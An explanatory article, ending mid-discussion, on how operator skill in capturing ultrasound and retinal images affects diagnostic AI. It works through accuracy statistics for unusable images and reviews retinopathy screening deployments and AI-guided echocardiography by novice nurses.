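# Diagnostic AI when image capture depends on human skill

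## How the person holding the device shapes what the software sees

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a medical image or video and returns a finding, for example that a lump is probably malignant or that a retina has signs of diabetic damage. Much of it works on images that a person captures by hand. A sonographer slides an ultrasound probe over the skin, or a nurse lines up a retinal camera with the patient's pupil. Capturing the image is called acquisition, as distinct from interpretation, and the person who does it is the operator. An image is usable if it is good enough to answer the diagnostic question.

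Huh and Park (2026) observe in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* that most AI research on ultrasound has focused on interpreting images. In many bedside failures, however, the limiting step is capturing the image. If the operator never finds the right view, neither an expert reader nor an algorithm can recover the missing information.

Operator dependence is how much an examination's result varies with who performs it. According to *Quantitative Ultrasound* (2014), a paper on measuring muscle, it is higher for ultrasound than for CT, MRI or DXA (an X-ray method for bone and body composition). The paper cites several studies in which different examiners measured muscles consistently, but advises caution about expecting that consistency in ordinary clinics.

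An ultrasound examination of a breast lump shows how much depends on the operator. The probe sends sound into the tissue, and the machine draws a thin slice of the body from the echoes. The operator decides where to put the probe and how far around the lump to search. Tilting the probe changes which slice appears on the screen. Pressing harder improves contact but squashes soft tissue. A slow pass captures a small lesion in many frames, while a fast one may capture it in so few that nobody notices it. The operator also sets the depth, which is how far into the body the picture reaches, and the gain, which is how strongly the machine amplifies the echoes. Too much gain can fill a harmless cyst with grey speckle, so that it resembles solid tissue. Finally, the operator freezes the picture, keeps a few frames out of hundreds, and decides when to end the examination.

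The operator's choices affect the diagnosis. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), focus, gain, compression and imaging plane determine whether a lesion's edges are visible and whether it appears taller than it is wide, a shape that raises suspicion of cancer. An image taken with the wrong pressure may look sharp but still show the wrong proportions.

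Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* that "acquisition is part of the model system". They sorted 387 studies of ultrasound models that offer some explanation of their output, and judging image quality was the main task in only four.

### Tacit skill

Operators learn most of this skill from other operators. Huh and Park describe training that still relies on apprenticeship and occasional bedside mentoring. Trainees learn at such different rates that the number of scans they have done is an unreliable measure of competence.

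The trainee is acquiring what is usually called tacit skill, a practical ability that its holder cannot fully put into rules. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who later summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) argues for it with the example of cyclists, who usually have no idea how they keep a bicycle upright, or have a wrong idea, and ride just as well. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Focal awareness is of what a person attends to, and subsidiary awareness is of what they rely on to do so, such as the small muscular corrections that keep the bicycle up. Cyclists know these corrections only through their result, and turning their full attention to them disrupts the riding.

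Several of Polanyi's examples resemble ultrasound scanning. Someone exploring a cavity with a probe feels the contact at its tip and hardly notices the pressure on the fingers. In medical percussion, a doctor combines skill in tapping the body with skill in judging the sound and feel. A sonographer similarly watches the screen while making hand corrections that he or she would struggle to list afterwards.

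Polanyi accepts that people teach these skills and that researchers can film an expert and break the movement into parts. Motion studies can identify some of the parts and help in training, and attention to the details makes a skill less tacit. But he calls such studies "always incomplete", because a learner who has practised every part still has to discover the knack of putting them together. Teaching also depends on the pupil's intelligent effort to fill in what the instruction leaves out. A manual for sonographers can contain the rule "press firmly enough for good contact", but a trainee still has to find out what that means on a thin patient or one in pain.

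A typical collection of medical images contains the frames that operators saved, but not their hand movements or the views they tried and abandoned. *Transforming obstetric ultrasound into data science* (2021) describes a project that recorded more of this process, collecting sonographers' eye movements, speech and probe motion along with the ultrasound video of pregnancy scans. A machine-learning model can learn a regularity from examples without anyone stating it, so Polanyi's argument about what people can put into words doesn't mean such a project must fail. But to learn the operator's skill, the model needs examples of the skill in use, and saved frames mostly show its results.

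### Four routes to error

Image capture can cause the software to give a wrong answer in four ways: the operator never captures the target, captures it badly, captures a good image unlike the training data, or chooses an image that already reflects a diagnosis.

Missing the target entirely is the hardest capture error to detect from the image. If the probe passes beside the lesion, or the endoscopist leaves a fold of bowel wall unexposed, the result is a good image of healthy tissue. Sometimes the anatomy is the cause, as when the appendix lies behind the first part of the large bowel, where ultrasound has trouble reaching it. Software can check whether the operator completed a protocol. For example, one lung ultrasound protocol has eight zones, and Huh and Park want guidance systems to enforce coverage of the zones so that a partial scan doesn't give false reassurance. Such a check finds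 a skipped zone but not a lesion that the operator missed within a zone marked complete.

Of the ways an operator can affect an image, software handles bad capture best. Blur, darkness and poor contact leave traces, so a model can learn to reject the affected images, as eye-screening software does with retinal photographs it classes as "ungradable". But Shi and colleagues point out that shadows and other ultrasound artefacts may carry diagnostic information, mislead, or do both. A dark band behind a breast lump can be a sign of poor contact or of cancer, so a filter that rejected every shadowed image would probably reject images from some of the sickest patients. A sharpness check also will not detect that the operator has pressed a lump out of shape.

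Good images that are unlike the training data are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. If x is the image and y is the true diagnosis, the model is developed on pairs from one distribution, P_dev(x, y), but the clinic's pairs come from another, P_use(x, y). P(y) may shift because fewer of the clinic's patients are sick. P(x | y), the distribution of images from patients with a given diagnosis, may also shift, because it depends on the operator. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the model flags, is an average over the images of sick patients, so a different operator can change it by producing different images, even if the software stays the same.

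The evidence is mixed on how much the person holding the device affects the software's output. *Deep learning in renal ultrasound* (2026) reports that when different doctors scan the same patient, a kidney-outlining model's Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between its outline and a reference outline, can vary by 5 to 7%. That variation is noticeable but modest, and a slightly inaccurate outline may not change a diagnosis. *Ensembled deep learning model outperforms human experts in diagnosing biliary atresia* (2021) describes a model that looks for a serious bile-duct disease of infants in ultrasound images of the gallbladder. Its developers repeatedly trained it on images from some machine brands, probe frequencies or years and tested it on images from the others, and its sensitivity stayed roughly between those of two human experts. However, these tests varied the equipment and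 the period rather than the operator's skill, so they don't show how well the model works when an untrained person captures the images.

Moving a model between workplaces can change several conditions at once. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026) distinguishes the radiology department, the bedside and the training programme, which differ in operator skill, image quality and the time available. Few studies can measure the effect of such a move. Shi and colleagues found a test on outside data in 62 of their 387 studies. They suggest keeping all images from some operators out of training and testing on those, which would separate the effect of the operator from that of the other differences.

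Software can partly detect this kind of shift through out-of-distribution detection, which compares an incoming image with the training data and raises a warning if it is too different. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, recommends this method but adds that approved and deployed systems seldom convey uncertainty with more than a simple confidence score. That score is a poor substitute because models can be overconfident on images unlike their training data.

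Finally, the operator's own judgement affects which images the software sees. A sonographer who suspects cancer will look for the frame in which the edge of the lump is most ragged, and save that one. If a model then correctly calls the frame malignant, part of the credit belongs to the sonographer. People routinely select the images used to build these datasets. In *Deep learning models of ultrasonography significantly improved the differential diagnosis performance* (2023), a study of lumps just under the skin, researchers collected five to eight frames per patient, screened them for suitable ones, and kept one greyscale frame and one with colour for blood flow. The measured accuracy of such a model therefore reflects both the selection and the model. A less experienced operator would give the same model a different frame, and a sonographer who wrongly thinks a lump is harmless may save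 the frame in which it looks most harmless. A single frame doesn't show what the operator discarded, but with the whole clip, developers can at least run the model on neighbouring frames and see whether its answer changes.

### Counting the patients without a usable image

Whether any of this appears in an accuracy figure depends on how researchers count. Sensitivity has a counterpart, specificity, which is the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears. Accuracy on usable images means both figures worked out only where the operator got an adequate image. Accuracy over all patients takes in everyone examined, failed captures included. If a patient without a usable image counts as negative, the two sensitivities are connected as follows (the bar means "given"):

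sensitivity over all patients = P(usable image | disease) × P(flagged | usable image, disease)

Developers usually advertise the second factor. The first depends on the operator, the patient, the device and how strictly "usable" is defined. A lenient definition raises the first factor but may lower the second, because the model then has to analyze worse images.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The operator gets a usable image from 70% of both the sick and the healthy patients, and on those images the model has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 70 sick patients with usable images, the model flags 66.5 on average. Of the 630 healthy patients with usable images, it clears 567 and wrongly flags 63. The other 30 sick and 270 healthy patients have no usable image, and the overall result depends on what happens to them.

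| Rule for patients without a usable image | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them from the count | 95% | 90% | about 130 of 700 |
| Send them home (count as negative) | 66.5% | 93% | about 130 of 1,000 |
| Refer them all (count as positive) | 96.5% | 63% | about 430 of 1,000 |
| Count every one as an error | 66.5% | 63% | matches no real policy |

Sending home everyone without a usable image gives a sensitivity of 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%. Specificity rises to 93%, but only because 270 healthy people count as correctly cleared without being properly examined. Referring them all instead misses just 3.5 sick patients, but it more than triples the number of referrals and lowers the share of referred people who are actually sick from 51% to 22%. It also assumes that they all turn up and that the specialist gets a usable image.

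The formula is also useful for comparing remedies. If patients with unusable images are sent home, a model with 99% sensitivity would raise overall sensitivity from 66.5% to 69.3%. With the old model, an operator who got usable images in 90% of patients would raise it to 85.5%, provided the model was as sensitive on the extra images as on the others.

The last row of the table is the "intention to diagnose" rule, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (2021) recommends to avoid overestimating accuracy. The rule counts an unclear result as a false negative if the patient is sick and as a false positive if the patient is healthy. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) applies it to ChatGPT's inconclusive answers on 300 masses near the womb. The rule is a deliberate worst case that no clinic could follow, because patients with unclear results would be sent home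 if sick and referred if healthy.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, use a study of CT scans for bladder cancer to show how much accuracy figures can depend on how inconclusive results are counted. Their case is slightly different, since the images were adequate but the reading was inconclusive in 15% of patients. Leaving those patients out gave 94% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Counting them as positive, which is how doctors would have treated them, gave 95% sensitivity and 83% specificity, and the share of positive results that were correct fell from 99% to 58%. They also found that only 35% of 1,156 accuracy studies reported inconclusive results adequately. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, found that better statistical methods exist but hardly anyone uses them.

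The example so far assumes that capture fails equally often in sick and healthy people, but there is no general reason why it should. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which the weight of the aortic valve, which increases with calcium deposits, was related to whether readers could interpret the image. Some tests instead fail more often in healthy people.

Suppose the operator gets a usable image in only 50% of sick patients but still in 70% of healthy ones. Failed captures barely increase, from 300 to 320 per 1,000 patients, and sensitivity and specificity on usable images stay at 95% and 90%. But if patients without a usable image go home, sensitivity over all patients falls from 66.5% to 47.5%, so the clinic misses more than half of the sick patients. Referring them all instead gives a sensitivity of 97.5%. A failed capture is now a weak sign of disease, since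 about 16% of patients without a usable image are sick, compared with 10% of all patients. The overall failure rate barely reflects this difference, so failure rates have to be available separately for the sick and the healthy.

Statisticians disagree about whether leaving out unusable cases is a mistake. In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) defend excluding them, provided that among patients with the same disease status, whether the test fails is unrelated to what it would have shown. In one of their simulations, the true sensitivity was 70%, and results were missing for 20% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Exclusion estimated sensitivity almost exactly but underestimated how common the disease was. The worst-case rule put sensitivity about a fifth too low.

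This correctly describes how the test performs once there is a result. A clinic that wants to know how many of its sick patients it will find also needs the first factor of the formula. Conditioning on a result is also doubtful when images are missing because the operator lacked skill. A deep or small lesion is hard to capture and probably hard to classify too. If so, the missing images are the difficult ones, and 95% is too optimistic a forecast of how the model would perform on them if a better operator obtained them.

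None of the rules in the table catches the failure in which the probe passes beside the lesion but the saved image is sharp, because the patient counts as having a usable image. A study that establishes disease independently, say by biopsy or later follow-up, will record a miss, while one that relies on an expert reading the same images will record a healthy patient, correctly cleared. Suppose this happened to 10 of the 70 sick patients with usable images in the first example, and the model flagged 57 of the other 60. A study relying on the expert would report a sensitivity of 95%. The true sensitivity would be 81% for those 70 patients and 57% for all 100 sick patients, with unusable cases sent home.

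## Diabetic eye screening: photographs the software cannot read

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, but early treatment can usually prevent blindness. Many health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. A human grader or a program checks the photographs for tiny bulges in the vessels, small bleeds and other signs, and patients whose damage is above a set severity go on to see an eye specialist.

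The photographs come from a fundus camera, named after the inner back surface of the eye. It lights the retina through the pupil and takes the picture through the same opening, so a small pupil gives a dark picture. Eye drops can widen (dilate) the pupil, but they blur vision for some hours and in a few people can trigger a dangerous rise in eye pressure. Many primary care clinics therefore use cameras made for undilated eyes and rely on a dark room to widen the pupil. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia*, a review of one such programme, describes patients waiting with the lights off before staff photograph them with a handheld camera. How often the staff try again depends on their judgement and on how long the patient is willing to continue.

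Each camera flash makes the pupil shrink, so Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, had Danish practice staff wait at least 20 seconds between photographs. The operator also has to seat the patient correctly, line the camera up with the pupil and focus. A camera slightly off-centre leaves a shadow or glare over part of the retina, and slight blur can hide the smallest bulges in the blood vessels, which are among the earliest signs of disease. Even a skilled operator cannot get a usable photograph of some eyes, such as those with a dense cataract.

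### From stored photographs to Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Its national screening programme, set up in 2013, aimed to reach at least 60% of patients but reached fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked trained graders. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested whether a deep-learning model from Google could do the grading by running it on photographs from the programme (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*).

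On 25,326 gradable images, the model's sensitivity for disease serious enough to refer was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. Specialists had mostly checked images on which the model and the graders disagreed. When the researchers adjusted for this, sensitivity fell to 86% for the model and 61% for the graders.

All of these figures describe accuracy on usable images. The model, the programme's grader or both had judged 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) ungradable, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them may have inflated the model's performance. The model seemed to assess image quality reasonably well. In a sample of images where it and the grader disagreed about gradability, specialists agreed with the model 71% of the time. But nobody in this study had to deal with a patient whose photograph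 the software had just rejected.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that were using the system. The nurses had previously sent their photographs to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take ten weeks. The software could in principle give one in under ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). That is more than the 15% rejected among the stored photographs, even though that figure also included images that only a human grader had rejected.

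Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, discussing the study in *From Proof of Concept to Production*, mentions clinics that took the pictures with the ceiling lights on. One nurse who could not get a clean picture took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair. Slow internet lengthened every retake, since each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse complained of screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of the day.

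A patient whose photograph failed had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes they believed were healthy. Ng adds that some patients avoided the system because its result might send them straight to a hospital. In response, the team had eye specialists review each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records, and referral was no longer automatic, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. This spared some patients the trip, but it required specialists' time, which the software was supposed to save.

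*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), published two years later, reports the system's accuracy in live use with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For vision-threatening disease, the system had an accuracy of 94.7%, with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. Retina specialists, who re-read every image as a safety check, had about the same specificity but a lower sensitivity of 84.8%.

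The prospective study and the field study probably describe largely the same deployment, with one team measuring how well the software graded and the other watching what happened around it, rather than a system that struggled in the field and a later, repaired version. The prospective study enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, and in April 2020 Beede described the field study as research done alongside a trial of the system's performance. The two papers also share researchers.

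The 2022 result therefore addresses only part of the worry that the field study raised. Distribution shift could have made the model grade photographs from busy clinics badly, and on the whole it did not, but the result doesn't show how many patients left without an answer. People could take part only if staff were able to photograph at least one eye. Ungradable images were cautiously treated as a reason for referral, but the paper's abstract combines them with retinopathy, swelling of the central retina and poor eyesight in one total of 2,412 referred patients, or 31.5%. If the specialist review that Beede describes also applied to the patients in this study, some people with unreadable photographs would not appear among the referrals.

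The margin of error on the accuracy figure (93.0 to 96.2%) is also about three times as wide as 7,651 independent results would give, so the estimate is probably based on a smaller set of cases.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) call several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven", including better attendance at referrals and more objective decisions about which images are ungradable. They also point out that the operator and camera problems had no validated solutions. Use of the model has grown a great deal since. In *Google Research at The Check Up*, Hassidim and Chou (2026) report over one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, but not what share ended without a grade.

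### Medical assistants and a trained photographer

The Thai studies did not compare operators with one another, but a study at Temple University in Philadelphia allows a partial comparison. Medical assistants took the photographs at nine primary care sites, while two eye clinics used a photographer trained in eye imaging. In primary care, 42.5% of the photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in the eye clinics. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reported these results, which were presented at a 2024 conference.

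It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to the operator, partly because nobody assigned patients or photographers at random. The comparison includes only two eye clinics, and the report does not give the number of patients or photographs, so a margin of error cannot be calculated. In the eye clinics, 24% of patients had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 13% in primary care. Sicker eyes are often harder to photograph because bleeding or a cataract can cloud the view, so the comparison may understate the photographer's contribution. But eye clinics are also more likely to have a properly dark room and to dilate pupils routinely, which would make the comparison overstate it.

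A few of the pictures showed the eyelid, or even the curtains on the wall, which suggests operator error whatever the patients were like. All the operators had received training on the camera, so the study's leader, Madelyn Class, suspected that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. She concluded that clinics would have to keep monitoring each photographer's results, and suggested that robotic cameras might remove some of the errors.

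### The same staff, with and without the software

Researchers at Stanford held more of these conditions constant. Their programme screened patients at seven primary care and endocrinology clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. For 18 months, retina specialists read the photographs remotely. The clinics then switched to IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), the first autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy that the US regulator authorized. They kept the same camera and largely the same medical assistants. Dow, Khan and colleagues (2023) analysed the next 12 months in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

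The clinics used no dilating drops. Patients sat for two minutes in a windowless room with the lights off and their eyes closed, and then the assistant took two photographs of each eye. The software first checked the quality of the photographs, and assistants could retake them up to four times. The software still gave no result in 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%).

Part of the reason is that IDx-DR rejected all four photographs if any one was inadequate. If failures were independent, a failure rate of only 11% per photograph would be enough to lose 36% of visits, because 0.89⁴ is about 0.63. Failures actually cluster, since a patient with a small pupil in one eye usually has one in the other. Still, the calculation shows why a percentage of photographs, as in the Temple study, cannot be compared with a percentage of visits without some conversion.

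Whether a photograph is "ungradable" depends on the reader's threshold as much as on the person who took it. One experienced retina specialist was willing to interpret 88% of the visits that the software had rejected, and a panel of specialists was willing to interpret 78%.

This suggested what Dow and colleagues call an AI-human hybrid workflow, in which the software grades the photographs it can and a specialist remotely reads the ones it rejects. The paper gives two figures for the share of visits that then end with a diagnosis, 95.6% and 91.6%. Judging by the arithmetic, the higher figure seems to rely on the single specialist's opinion of what was readable and the lower one on the panel's. Either way, most patients with rejected photographs would no longer need to travel for an examination.

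It is unclear how often the specialist is right about those photographs, because the paper's accuracy figures for human readers come only from patients whose images the software had accepted. For those patients, the specialists' sensitivity was 69.5% against an in-person examination, while the software's was 95.5%. Specialists may miss more disease when they grade murky photographs. Among eyes that neither the software nor the specialist could grade, 36 later had an in-person examination. Only one could not be assessed, because of a cataract, and three of the other 35 had more than mild disease.

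The hybrid workflow also sends the software's positive results to a specialist, because IDx-DR raised many false alarms in these clinics. Its specificity was 60.3%, and fewer than half of the patients it flagged had the disease. When the researchers simulated a specialist's check of every positive result, specificity rose to 98.2% and sensitivity stayed at 95.5%. These numbers come from 80 patients, only about 22 of whom had the disease, and most were examined because the software had flagged them or failed to grade them. Dow and colleagues think that dark images taken through undilated pupils caused some of the false alarms. If so, poor image capture led the software to misread some photographs as well as reject others.

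### Drops, training and newer cameras

IDx-DR had done much better in the trial that led to its authorization. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people in primary care clinics, and it could grade the photographs of 96.1% of them. When undilated photographs failed, the trial staff gave the patient dilating drops and tried again, which the Stanford clinics did not do. Many primary care clinics can't easily do the same, because dilation needs staff who are authorized to give the drops and have time to watch the patient afterwards.

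Training also helps, though the Stanford results suggest a smaller effect. After the assistants received more training, the share of visits that the software could grade rose from 63.5% to over 70%, still without drops. Dow and colleagues report this in passing and without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

The best recent figures come from a newer system, AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials with 1,210 patients in total. The operators had never photographed a retina before, and they used either a desktop or a handheld camera. They had up to three attempts to take a picture the software could use. If all three failed, the patient received drops and the operator had three more attempts. More than 99% of patients ended up with usable images, and in the first trial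 88% of participants never needed drops. Sensitivity was 92 to 93% and specificity 89 to 94%.

The researchers also measured operator dependence directly, which is rare. Three novices photographed each of about 20 people, and the software's results agreed across operators 98% of the time with the desktop camera and 95% with the handheld one, so results from the handheld camera depended slightly more on who took the photographs.

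The desktop model was the Topcon NW400, which the Stanford clinics also used, so a better camera cannot be the whole explanation. AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye, which leaves fewer chances for a photograph to fail. At the 11% failure rate from the earlier calculation, a system that needs two good photographs would lose about 20% of visits, compared with 36% for one that needs four. One photograph covers less of the retina, but the reference examination in these trials used wide-field images, so a lesion outside the frame would have counted against the software.

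Ordinary clinics may not match these results. Most of the authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS or for its regulatory consultants. The trials excluded people with blurred vision or vision loss that glasses could not correct, which probably ruled out many people with cataracts. Trial operators also have time for six attempts, which clinic staff may lack. In a US trial now testing AI screening in community health centres, the operators are research assistants rather than clinic staff, and they get two days of training with competency checks, according to the protocol, *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (2025).

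AI grading has also performed well in England, where a national programme employs trained screeners who routinely dilate the pupils. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease there, and similar performance across population subgroups. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites a separate evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in the English programme, which found that such software could cost-effectively replace the first human grader. But replacing the grader would not change the photographer's job, so we can learn little from the English results about what happens when a clinic has a busy nurse take the photographs.

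### What a refusal costs

When a system rejects a poor photograph, staff can see that the capture failed and act on it. In the Danish study, Krogh and colleagues had staff in ten general practices photograph patients without drops and run the pictures through RetinaLyze, a commercial program that can return "insufficient image quality" as a result. It never did, although two human quality checkers classed 18.6% of the same pictures as ungradable. Their standard was fairly strict, because a picture counted as ungradable if either checker rejected it.

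The patients later had dilated photographs taken at an eye clinic, which provided an independent diagnosis. The software's sensitivity was 73.7% across all 336 images in the analysis and 80.0% when the poor images were excluded. The difference comes from very few cases. The software classified 58 of the 62 poor images as healthy, and two of those 58 came from eyes with retinopathy. Those two patients would have gone home falsely reassured, with nothing on record to suggest that the photograph was at fault.

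By the same numbers, if the software had rejected all the poor images, the clinics would have had to re-examine 58 more eyes to find two with disease. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed disease is and how hard it is for the patient to come back. It may well be worthwhile in a Danish town, but that is less obvious in rural Thailand.

A strict threshold can also exclude useful photographs. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) tested a deep-learning model on 19,408 photographs taken without pupil dilation, using eight types of camera. The model had better sensitivity and specificity than human graders, even on the 20.9% of photographs that were ungradable. Many rejected photographs therefore still contain information about disease, but it isn't necessarily safe for the model to grade them, since the human graders may have done very badly.

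When the software refuses to grade a photograph, the patient is protected only if someone examines the eye afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) found that 69.2% of patients with a positive AI result in the Stanford programme saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days. If patients with ungradable photographs were equally likely to go, then with 36.5% of visits ungradable, about 11% of everyone screened would get neither a grade nor an examination. The real figure could be higher, because an unreadable photograph gives patients less reason to take a day off work than a positive result does.

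Sending the rejected photographs to a specialist avoids many of these trips, but it takes time. In the Stanford programme, the AI workflow returned results within 48 hours, while the hybrid workflow took up to a week. Among patients whose result called for referral, 35.5% of the AI group came to the university's own eye institute, compared with 11.7% of the hybrid group. The study was not randomized, and its comparison counted only visits to that institute, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) cites a trial in Rwanda that gives better evidence that speed matters. In that trial, 51.5% of referred patients attended when they heard the AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for a human grader.

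Retaking the photograph while the patient is still in the chair avoids both the trip and the wait. But this requires an operator who knows what went wrong with the first one and, preferably, is allowed to give the drops.

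## Heart, lung and abdominal ultrasound by novices guided by software

Acquisition guidance is software that gives an ultrasound operator instructions for moving the probe during the scan and assesses whether the view is good enough, whereas an eye-screening program rejects a photograph after the operator has taken it. In the editorial *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* (2026), Kapoor, Wallach and colleagues call operator dependence the central reason AI matters in bedside ultrasound. Guidance is the most direct attempt to reduce that dependence.

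Most of the evidence concerns the heart. A heart ultrasound, or echocardiogram, consists of standard views, each showing a different slice through the organ. The operator places the probe beside the breastbone for the parasternal views, on the lower left chest near the tip of the heart for the apical views, and below the ribs for the subcostal views. Bone and air block ultrasound, so a probe slightly out of place may show mostly rib shadow or lung.

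### How the software guides the hand

The best-documented system is Caption Guidance. *Utility of a deep-learning algorithm to guide novices to acquire echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and Hong, 2021) reports a test of it with nurses. The software estimates from each live image how far the probe is from the best position for the wanted view, which movement would improve the picture, and whether the picture is already good enough for diagnosis. It uses only the image, with no sensor tracking the probe.

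The movement needed to get from the probe's current placement to the wanted view has six components, three for position and three for angle. To train the model, 15 sonographers scanned people of varied build and heart health while the developers recorded the probe's placement and the images, collecting more than five million data points. If T_now is the probe's current position and angle, written as a matrix, and T_goal is that of the wanted view, the movement needed is T_now⁻¹T_goal. The recordings include both, so the model can learn which images go with which movements. In use, it must estimate the movement from the image alone. The estimate is reliable as long as a new patient's heart looks, from a given wrong position, much as other people's hearts did from there. A heart that lies at an unusual angle may look different, so the estimate may be unreliable.

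The instructions come from a further set of about 500,000 labels, in which sonographers and cardiologists rated images and suggested movements. The software can display 81 different instructions, such as to rotate the probe slowly counterclockwise, but only when the algorithm recognizes something in the image. An operator who is completely lost therefore gets the least help despite needing it most, and has only a marked starting point on a diagram of the body, a sample picture of the view and the quality meter.

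The operator moves the probe in whichever direction raises the bar on the quality meter. If the bar drops as the probe slides towards the breastbone, for example, the operator moves it outwards instead. A mark on the bar shows the level needed for diagnosis. Once the operator has kept the picture above that mark for two seconds, the software saves the clip, which can last up to four seconds. If two minutes pass without success, the software offers to save the best two seconds so far. The developers set the mark high because they preferred rejecting some good clips to accepting bad ones. Operators used the fallback in a high proportion of patients, and most of the clips saved that way were still good enough.

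All of these estimates concern the probe, but a sonographer who gets a poor picture may also ask the patient to roll further onto the left side, or to breathe out and hold. Trainers in the rural Australian study described below taught positioning and breathing in person. A low reading on the meter can mean either that the operator is holding the probe badly or that no better picture is available in this patient. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, writes that the algorithm may do worse in children and in patients with obesity or unusual anatomy, and leaves it to the sonographer to recognize these cases. Following an instruction also takes some tacit skill, since a beginner told to rotate the probe slowly may let it slide or tilt at the same time.

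Most guidance systems choose one movement at a time from the current image. Schueler, van Gorp and van Sloun (2026), in *Ultrasound Operator Guidance Using World Modeling and Retrieval Based Action Planning*, argue that this fails when the image is ambiguous. A cross-section of the carotid artery in the neck looks much the same at several heights, so it doesn't show which way the target lies. Their system searches earlier recordings for similar images and builds sequences of up to six movements that operators made from those points. It picks the sequence most likely to reach the target, gives the operator the first movement, and plans again from the next image. In replayed scans of people left out of the training data, it reached the target in 86% of attempts, compared with 52% and 43% for systems modelled on two earlier methods. It succeeded in 83% of attempts in a live test on new volunteers.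 Looking ahead seems to matter, since limiting the system to one step cut its success from 92% to 76% on a small validation set. But the training recordings came from only 31 volunteers, and the system can suggest a way around awkward anatomy only if someone in the recordings had similar anatomy.

### Eight nurses and 240 patients

Narang and colleagues studied eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. After an hour of teaching and nine practice scans, each nurse scanned 30 patients at two US hospitals, using the Caption Guidance software to attempt ten views per patient. Five cardiologists then judged whether each examination was good enough to assess particular features of the heart by eye. A majority judged it good enough in 98.8% of patients for each of three assessments: the size of the left ventricle, which pumps blood around the body, how well that ventricle pumps, and fluid around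 the heart. For the size of the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs, the figure was 92.5%. The researchers had set a target of 80%. The study was designed to support the software's authorization in the United States.

These percentages measure whether the images were adequate. As Elnaeem also stresses, they don't show that anyone reached the right diagnosis. For example, among patients whose nurse and sonographer scans were both adequate to check for fluid, the sonographer's scan showed fluid in only three. The nurses' scans showed it in all three, but three patients are far too few to estimate how often a guided nurse would miss it.

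There is more evidence on the other questions because sonographers scanned the same patients without the software and the cardiologists read both sets of scans. The two readings agreed on the size of the left ventricle in 95.7% of patients, but most patients had a normal-sized ventricle, and calling every one normal would have given 88% agreement. Of the 27 ventricles that looked enlarged on the sonographer's scan, 19 also looked enlarged on the nurse's scan and eight looked normal. For the left atrium, the chamber that feeds the left ventricle, 32 of 52 enlarged cases looked enlarged on the nurse's scan.

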